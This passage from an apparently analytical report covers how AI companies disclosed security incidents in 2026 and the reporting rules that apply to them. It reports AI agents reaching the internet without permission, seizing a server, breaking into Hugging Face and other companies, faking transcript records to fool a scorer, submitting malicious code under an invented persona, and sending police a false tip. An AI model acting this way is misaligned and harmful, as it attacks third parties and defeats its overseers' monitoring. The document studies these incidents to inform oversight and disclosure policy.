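By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed fixes for 629 flaws, only 12% of those the company had reported across all severities. It had shown 421 fixes in late August, according to Garrity, so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in ten weeks. At that rate they would need about four more years to fix the other 4,458, and the models would still be finding new ones. The situation is somewhat better than this, because Anthropic misses some repairs and some of the reports describe minor flaws or things that aren't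 flaws. But most of the known flaws were still open when Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers until people have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, studied security fixes that were visible in Firefox's public code but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks for six releases. A head start therefore has to cover the time it takes to write a fix and get it installed.

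Defenders might have made better use of the head start with more money and more people. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that models that write fixes as well as find flaws could reduce the burden on maintainers. It reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who had been sceptical, came to call some of the results "pretty good". The foundation was a launch partner, so it had reason to be hopeful. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, more than four months into the seven-month head start.

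### Power and publicity

Critics of the restriction think it mostly benefited Anthropic. The company chose who could use the model, and many of its launch partners were among the richest firms in the world. With its announcement, Anthropic also persuaded much of the press that its model was the best at finding flaws, though outsiders couldn't fully check the evidence.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, objects more broadly to delaying a model's release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. Anthropic had been using a version of Mythos internally since 24 February. A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it to develop the next one, so its private models pull further ahead of anything outsiders can examine. According to the essay, if a future model has dangerous goals, or serves a few people at everyone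 else's expense, the decisive steps will probably happen inside the company before any public release. Delaying the release would then protect nobody and would make the public and lawmakers slower to notice what was happening.

The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release helps rival developers speed up their research. Its case for releasing Mythos early depends on the judgement that models this capable pose little risk of catastrophe. That may be true, but attacks on hospitals or banks are worth preventing even if they aren't global catastrophes. The argument applies better to models that can do most AI research by themselves than to Mythos, whose main danger was hacking.

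What happened after the June release better supports the charge of concentrated power. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Because one company controlled Mythos 5, one government's order was enough to leave defenders who had come to rely on it without access for 18 days, over a dispute they had no part in.

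Anthropic widened access in October, when it opened a scheme with three levels of access to which security professionals could apply. In April it had suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the long term, but Anthropic still ran the October scheme itself. The repairs could be useful even if Anthropic was also glad of the publicity.

### Which figures would decide

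Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show the most informative figure, which would be the share of serious flaws repaired on users' own devices before the Kimi weights came out. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "patched upstream" means the maintainers have made a repair. The count covers only open-source projects, and the May update didn't report how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed. If the partners had fixed most of their flaws and distributed the fixes by November, the delay protected a great many people, even with open-source software lagging. If they had fixed only one in eight, as the open-source maintainers had, the delay mainly let a few companies learn about their own flaws early.

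Someone could test whether the repairs needed the restricted model by giving Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that was publicly available in April, the same code and budget, and counting how many of the flaws it finds. Companies used another publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, which hints that the restricted model may not have been necessary. If the older models find most of what Mythos Preview found, the useful part of Project Glasswing was the money and organisation, which didn't depend on secrecy. Withholding the model would still have kept its skill at exploits from attackers.

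It would also help to know how many of the withheld flaws other people found independently. Garrity counted 18 that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them, but those cases were harmless. Attackers who find a flaw keep quiet, so investigators would have to search records of real break-ins for flaws that were in Anthropic's ledger at the time. A rise in such break-ins after November, especially at organisations outside Project Glasswing, would suggest that the restriction had been preventing some attacks and that those organisations had needed more help while it lasted.

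Anthropic's figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 repairs when the ledger listed only 202. In November the company lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

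## How quickly AI companies have disclosed their own incidents

A company can be slow to disclose an incident because it noticed the incident late, or because it noticed and kept quiet. News reports often add the two delays together, but better monitoring shortens the first, while a disclosure deadline shortens only the second. For several incidents in 2026, companies, victims and reporters have published enough dates to separate the two delays.

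### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest timeline of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned. By 26 May, agents had reached the open internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the internet access.

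On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that they were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the server late on 4 July. The next day investigators found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. The company took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

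The agents were back on the internet within a day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't notice what its agents were doing. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police but didn't yet know whose system it was. OpenAI got in touch the following day, as a customer worried about its own data.

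Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to stop the test. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

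### How much of the delay was silence

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article that relies on a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the start of the break-in on 11 July. OpenAI says nine of those days passed before it knew that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face the day it found out and the public a day later.

Other accounts differ slightly. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites four people who told Reuters that the companies first communicated on 20 July, but OpenAI says it made contact on 17 July. Both could be right if the earlier message was a routine enquiry that didn't reach Hugging Face's leaders. Security Affairs' *Reuters* quotes a report that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18–19 July. If so, OpenAI was silent for two or three days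 instead of one, which is still quick.

But some people at OpenAI had known parts of the story for weeks. One team saw forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and the staff who answered the June alert understood two weeks before the break-in that agents were using the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't grasp the message board's importance when they dealt with the July outage. So part of OpenAI's delay in recognizing the problem came from employees failing to tell, or convince, each other that something was wrong.

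OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

It is harder to say whether telling outsiders earlier would have helped. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw one day after investigating the outage, but it said nothing publicly about the agents that had taken over the server. A public report on 6 July would have given Hugging Face five days' notice, though nobody knew then that the agents would go there. The report might have done more good inside OpenAI, because somebody senior would have had to approve it and might have questioned restarting the tests the next day. That is speculation, but a duty to report near misses could easily have this effect.

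Hugging Face, by contrast, published three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. In its post, it explained that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had used an open-weight model on its own computers. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they needed one, which they could act on immediately.

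### What OpenAI told later, and what it left out

In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI didn't mention the signs in May and June or the outage in July. It also said the agents had been looking for test answers, a claim that METR and Redwood Research later corrected. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face released a 23-page account of the attack at about the same time, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures.

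On 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message board and the July outage in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The late May sightings and the 27 June decision became public only in the technical report, 36 days after the first statement. Sabin (2026) led with those warnings in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

OpenAI therefore disclosed the most embarrassing facts last. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since OpenAI had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. But its staff had investigated the June alert when it happened, so in July the company presumably had a record of their decision, and attackers would have gained nothing from learning about it. OpenAI had brought in outside lawyers to help with its response, and lawyers tend to discourage early admissions. This may explain the order better than any danger from disclosing the facts sooner.

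The technical report also doesn't include the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, any code, or the examples of agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's report is shorter but contains code and evidence from its systems.

The prompt would show whether anyone had told the agents what was off limits. If nobody had, other developers could start by writing clearer instructions; otherwise, the problem lies deeper, in the agents' training. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use or adapt, so publishing OpenAI's version would probably have helped attackers very little. OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about the prompt. The risk of helping attackers also doesn't explain why the report leaves out messages that OpenAI had already shown at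 a hacker conference. The report also withholds the name of a company whose customer's account the agents used for storage, which seems fair because OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the company's own systems.

Outsiders discovered some of OpenAI's other incidents. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such cases on his weblog, describes how four researchers found the agents' posts on public wikis in September. Three of them then reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and announced in October that it had found edits by agents and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

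On 28 July OpenAI said it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. That may still be true, but OpenAI had either missed the attack on RubyGems in its review or found it and not told the public.

### Anthropic checks its logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides the best evidence of what a company does when nobody else has noticed its incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. On Monday 27 July it told two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed anything, but it couldn't reach the third. It published its account on 30 July.

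In all three cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, had used machines connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

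Anthropic had missed the earliest incidents for about three months. A less thorough search could have missed them permanently, because they took place in only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36% chance.

Anthropic was prompt once it knew, but it let a weekend pass before telling the victims. Claude had got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which other intruders could have used in the meantime. Anthropic doesn't explain the delay, and it may have needed the time to work out whom to call. But breaking into someone's database is serious enough that it could reasonably have called them over the weekend.

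### Meta and Google wait for a reporter

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular. According to The News, The Information had reported the incident earlier that day, adding that the model had altered the other company's internal systems. Meta said only that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability". Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that a spokesperson promised "a full retrospective" once Meta had all the facts. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's safeguards and monitoring in a letter of 7 August.

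Meta may have been about to announce the incident anyway. Without knowing when it found out, nobody can say how long it kept quiet.

Google's case is clearer. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, again in a test by Irregular. Google knew in July but confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, seven to 11 weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was by then one of the only AI developers that hadn't disclosed such a lapse.

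Google's reason was that the incidents weren't serious enough. It said the model had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise, stopped each time it realised the mistake, and caused no harm. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model also took no information.

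These reasons suggest that the incidents were minor, but disclosing them could still have been useful to the public. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved a model that stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic disclosed it within a week. Even if Gemini behaved well, other developers could have learned from the mistake that connected it to the internet. Google was also judging its own model, and a company that has to disclose only what it considers misalignment can avoid disclosure by calling an incident something else.

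### A government test goes wrong

Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AISI ran its own hacking tests with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. A bystander publicly warned the project's maintainers. AISI found no evidence of harm, and by 5 August it had published a detailed paper, which Willison summarises.

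AISI has no product to sell, so it had less reason than a company to keep quiet, though it still had to admit that its own arrangements had exposed strangers to attack. When it published its first paper, AISI wasn't sure how far the model had understood that its targets were real people. For a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, it replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

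That experiment took weeks, and its result is a reason to worry more, because it makes it less likely that the model was merely confused. But AISI didn't need to finish the experiment before telling the public what had happened, and it published the facts about two months before the explanation.

### Claude on other people's websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, but it didn't name the sites. By the next day the New York Times had learned from two sources that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. The department hadn't processed any of them, according to the newspaper, as quoted by Willison.

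In another case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The complaint covers both the time Anthropic took to find the mistake and the time it then took to report it. The police had good reason not to care which was longer, because a detective who believed the tip could have spent those two months on a false lead. Anthropic could have prevented that only by monitoring its agents closely enough to notice the mistake within hours. If it took weeks to find the mistake, even an immediate report would have come too late.

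Anthropic withheld the names of the websites, much as the Washington Post withheld the names of the countries that hosted CIA prisons, and for about as long. Leaving out a small business is sensible, because naming it might attract other intruders. But the State Department's visa form was already public, so attackers would have learned very little from its being named, and Americans have an obvious interest in knowing that a company's software had been applying for visas.

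### When the customer is the attacker

Companies also learn that customers are using their models to do harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it has linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November, about two months after first detecting the attacks.

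That delay is easier to defend than Google's, because the people in immediate danger were told first. Security researchers mostly complained about the report's content. It didn't list indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations could have looked for in their own logs. Anthropic said the hackers had mainly used common, openly available tools, so there may have been few distinctive traces to list. It may also have shared some privately. But the attackers already knew their own addresses, so publishing them would mainly have helped defenders, though the attackers would then have switched to new ones and become harder to follow.

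Companies may need to disclose less detail about incidents involving biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic made a statement about accounts it had blocked over activity related to such weapons. Publishing the questions those users asked may show others what to ask, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. A company can safely publish the number of accounts, when it blocked them and whether it told the authorities, and outsiders could use that information to see whether the problem is growing.

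Reports of misuse are weaker evidence of candour than reports of a company's own mistakes, because catching a spy makes the company look vigilant and its model look powerful. Anthropic had much less to gain from admitting that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the police.

### The intervals compared

The table counts from the start of each incident. Where a source gives only the month, the figures are ranges.

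| Incident | Before the organisation knew | From knowing to telling the public | Total | What came just before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days | The victim's own disclosure |
| AISI's test | Unknown | Unknown | 11 days | Nothing public |
| Anthropic's three break-ins (earliest case) | 12–16 weeks | 6 days | 13–17 weeks | OpenAI's statement |
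| Claude's false tip to the police | Unknown | Unknown | 10–14 weeks | Nothing public |
| Google's three break-ins | 4–13 weeks | 7–11 weeks | 16–20 weeks | An approach from the Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI's agents at RubyGems | Unknown | Unknown | About four months | Outside researchers published it |
| Meta's break-in | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A report in The Information |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Unknown | About two months | Unknown | Nothing public |

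OpenAI had the shortest known silence, at one day, but it also had the least choice about disclosing. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly and gone to the police, and it knew from OpenAI's enquiry who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's speed therefore shows little about what it would do if a victim hadn't noticed. Anthropic's six days are more impressive because the victims it reached didn't know about the incidents.

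The second column also shows why a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident isn't enough. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have met a seven-day deadline for their July disclosures, even though Anthropic's earliest victim went about three months without knowing. A rule also needs to require companies to monitor for incidents, for example by reviewing test records within a week of each test.

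Like the record of held stories, the table includes only cases that became public. If Google's incidents had stayed secret, the table would make the industry look much better.

### Whether danger explains the waiting

The clearest case in which danger justified withholding information involved only a small detail. OpenAI's first statement about the incident didn't name the software whose flaw had let its agents onto the internet, because JFrog was still working on a fix. OpenAI named the software a week later, after JFrog had released a version with fixes. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it didn't prevent OpenAI from announcing the incident.

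Anthropic had a similar reason to tell the victims before the public, and to withhold most of its transcripts, which could have identified them. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week. Protecting the victims could justify the three days between telling them and publishing, especially since Anthropic was still trying to reach the third victim.

None of the longer silences has an explanation of this kind. Google said its incidents weren't important enough, and Meta said it was still investigating. An investigation is a good reason to withhold conclusions, but Hugging Face and AISI both published the main facts before finishing their investigations. In the espionage case, early publicity might have warned the attackers that Anthropic was watching, but that reason mostly no longer applied once Anthropic had banned their accounts.

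### Whether one disclosure led to another

Anthropic says it searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it urged other developers to search theirs. Without that disclosure, the victims of Anthropic's incidents might still not know about them. OpenAI's blog post produced this large benefit without including the agents' traces or the full technical report.

The effect may have spread further through Irregular. Anthropic told the testing company about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. Nine days later OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in another of Irregular's misconfigured tests, and Meta confirmed its incident the same day. Google also learned of its incidents in July. A contractor that had found a fault in one client's tests would naturally check the others, though none of the companies has confirmed that it learned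 of its incidents this way.

Disclosure seems to have prompted companies to look for incidents more than to report them. Google kept its incidents private while three rivals disclosed theirs. It could see that the others had received subpoenas, letters from senators and bad headlines, and it may have concluded that staying silent would be less harmful. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Fortune that customers were already giving security more weight when choosing an AI supplier, which increases the commercial risk of disclosing incidents.

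Even the people best placed to learn from a disclosure don't always do so. AISI began its test four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests, but it still let agents without their usual safeguards use the open internet. OpenAI's first statement described agents escaping from a closed environment, so AISI might not have seen its relevance to a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI might have been more careful if it had known about Anthropic's three incidents, in which models that already had internet access attacked real companies by mistake. Anthropic found those incidents the day before AISI's test began but didn't publish them until two days after it ended.

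## Who besides the company gets to see what is withheld

A private call from Anthropic on 24 July could have warned AISI, whose test began the next day, without telling the public anything. Those told in confidence can often use a finding as well as the public could, with less risk of helping an attacker. But they can stand in for the public only if they see enough to judge the company and can act on it. Regulators can fine a company, but American law so far gives them short reports on a few kinds of incident. Outside evaluators such as METR have read far more, but they can't order a company to do anything.

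### What companies must tell governments

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require the largest AI developers to report some incidents. A guide by METR, updated on 28 July 2026, sets out the rules.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline after discovery | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
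| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | January 2027 |
| The EU's code of practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

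The American laws apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act generally applies from 10²⁵ calculations, and the code explains how a company can comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta hasn't, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

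An American report needs little more than the date and a brief summary, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Under the European code, a company must explain the root cause, the chain of events and what it has done to correct the problem. It must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

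Very little of this reaches the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, although from 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary without the companies' names. Some state laws also limit what officials can share about models that companies use internally. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because the federal government would be the one to respond to a national security threat, and it can't act on a report that stays in a state office in Illinois.

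SB 53 covers dangerous capabilities to some extent. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. That is slow for this industry. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after it began using a version internally, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the announcement.

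The penalties are small too. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

### The Hugging Face break-in under American law

All three American laws define a reportable incident in the same words, though only California's was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI might not have had to report it.

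Three of the law's four categories require actual harm. They cover deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, deaths or injuries after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and catastrophes, meaning events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The remaining category requires no harm, but the incident must meet three conditions at once:

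- the model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- it did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour
- the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the condition about tests, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because when they wrote in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

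Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent had faked part of the record so that it appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. But whenever the agents wrote down why they wanted to tamper with transcripts, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, but a regulator could reply that OpenAI's staff rely on the same transcripts to see what their agents are doing.

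The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk a little, and that this incident was far from causing mass injury. One could still argue that it met the condition, because about 700 agents took part in the attack and the law lists autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe. But the company is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and its lawyers are unlikely to argue that this one does.

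Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the law has the order wrong. A company has no duty to report until it knows that its model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, which is what an investigation would determine. In this case, three outsiders with more than a thousand transcripts took six days to find out how far the agents had gone in faking their records.

Even a clear duty to report wouldn't have sped up OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day, ahead of both a 72-hour deadline (23 July) and California's deadline (4 August). A duty would have mattered more for Google, which kept quiet for weeks about Gemini's three break-ins. But if the break-ins did no harm, as Google says, the American definition probably doesn't cover them.

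Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in hacking or biology, and security failures. To keep the burden down, a company could send a simple notice at first and the details once it had dealt with the incident. Less urgent matters could wait for periodic reports, which might combine several companies' incidents without naming the companies. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a duty to report doesn't discourage companies from looking for problems.

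Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that a broader reporting duty would bring in many trivial reports and that state offices often lack the expertise to sort them. They want agencies to hire staff and use outside auditors. They also want governments to share reports with each other, which Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows when a foreign country has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### What the European Commission has asked

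By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to this kind of testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the exemption might cover that model. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the exemption probably doesn't cover because it was already on sale.

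If the lawyers are right about the internal model, Europe's more detailed reporting rules would not cover the systems outsiders know least about. Arnold and Llerena want American law, by contrast, to extend to models the public can't use, because companies often run their most capable models internally with fewer safeguards.

### A sentence about what is missing

METR usually begins its published reviews of companies with a redaction statement, a sentence or short paragraph on whether the company removed anything that mattered to METR's conclusions.

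In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the report with and without redactions and judged the redactions "justified on balance". By the following spring, METR had a standard wording for such findings. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

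A redaction statement helps because someone who has read a blacked-out passage can tell other readers whether it would change the verdict. But the statement only covers material that the evaluator saw and wanted to publish, not files that the company never handed over or criticisms that the evaluator decided to soften.

METR used the statement in three very different situations in 2026.

| | OpenAI's break-in (August) | Anthropic's misalignment risk (October) | Anthropic's research speed (November) |
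|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers read | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews |
| Time | Six days on site | A "relatively lightweight" review | Eleven weeks |
| The company's power over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could redact anything or veto publication | Could redact non-public information |
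| The redaction statement | Nothing important removed, except where noted | Nothing removed | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days at the end of July. It chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

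On the first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts could show how the attack worked, but not what the other agents on the message board were doing. The researchers noted such gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the last visit, they had a much larger set, selected by searching for any use of the message board. To check its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

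The researchers also corrected mistakes during the extra visits. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would probably have published a confused account of who was in charge.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

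Readers probably lost little from these cuts, but they lost more from what the researchers had agreed not to study. This included the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The decision of 27 June to let the test continue fell within the dates under study, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff had handled warnings. So even though the redaction statement was accurate, the public has only OpenAI's account of the part of the story that reflects most on the company.

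The narrow scope let the researchers start while OpenAI was still investigating and finish within a month. They also answered a question that OpenAI's report had left open by omitting the prompt. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified flaw to attack its target, and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. Other developers can learn from this, without seeing the exact wording, that clear instructions about method aren't enough.

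### Two reviews of Anthropic

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to much less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. The reviewers made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but didn't change their conclusions.

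The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. This is a good argument for having an outsider read the withheld material, because the public learned that it made the company look worse.

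The veto is still a problem because if Anthropic had used it, there would have been no redaction statement, and readers might never have known that a review existed. A statement that a company removed nothing is less reassuring when the company could have stopped the whole document.

METR secured better terms for its November assessment of research speed, including the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with the 18 or so person-days Wijk and colleagues had on site at OpenAI.

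METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. But METR also said that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

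Anthropic's reason, that the information could accelerate other developers, is more plausible here than for most redactions. Evidence about how AI speeds up research may well show a rival which kinds of work to hand over to AI. But readers can't tell how much of the withheld evidence would have helped a rival.

One omission from Anthropic's August report is harder to defend. The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less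 than two".

Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But admitting that the true figure might be above two would not have given rivals a method to copy. By November Anthropic had let METR publish the 1.97, so the number can't have been very dangerous. Without an outside reader, the public would have had no way to know that the company was less sure in private.

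### What a reader can infer from the verdict

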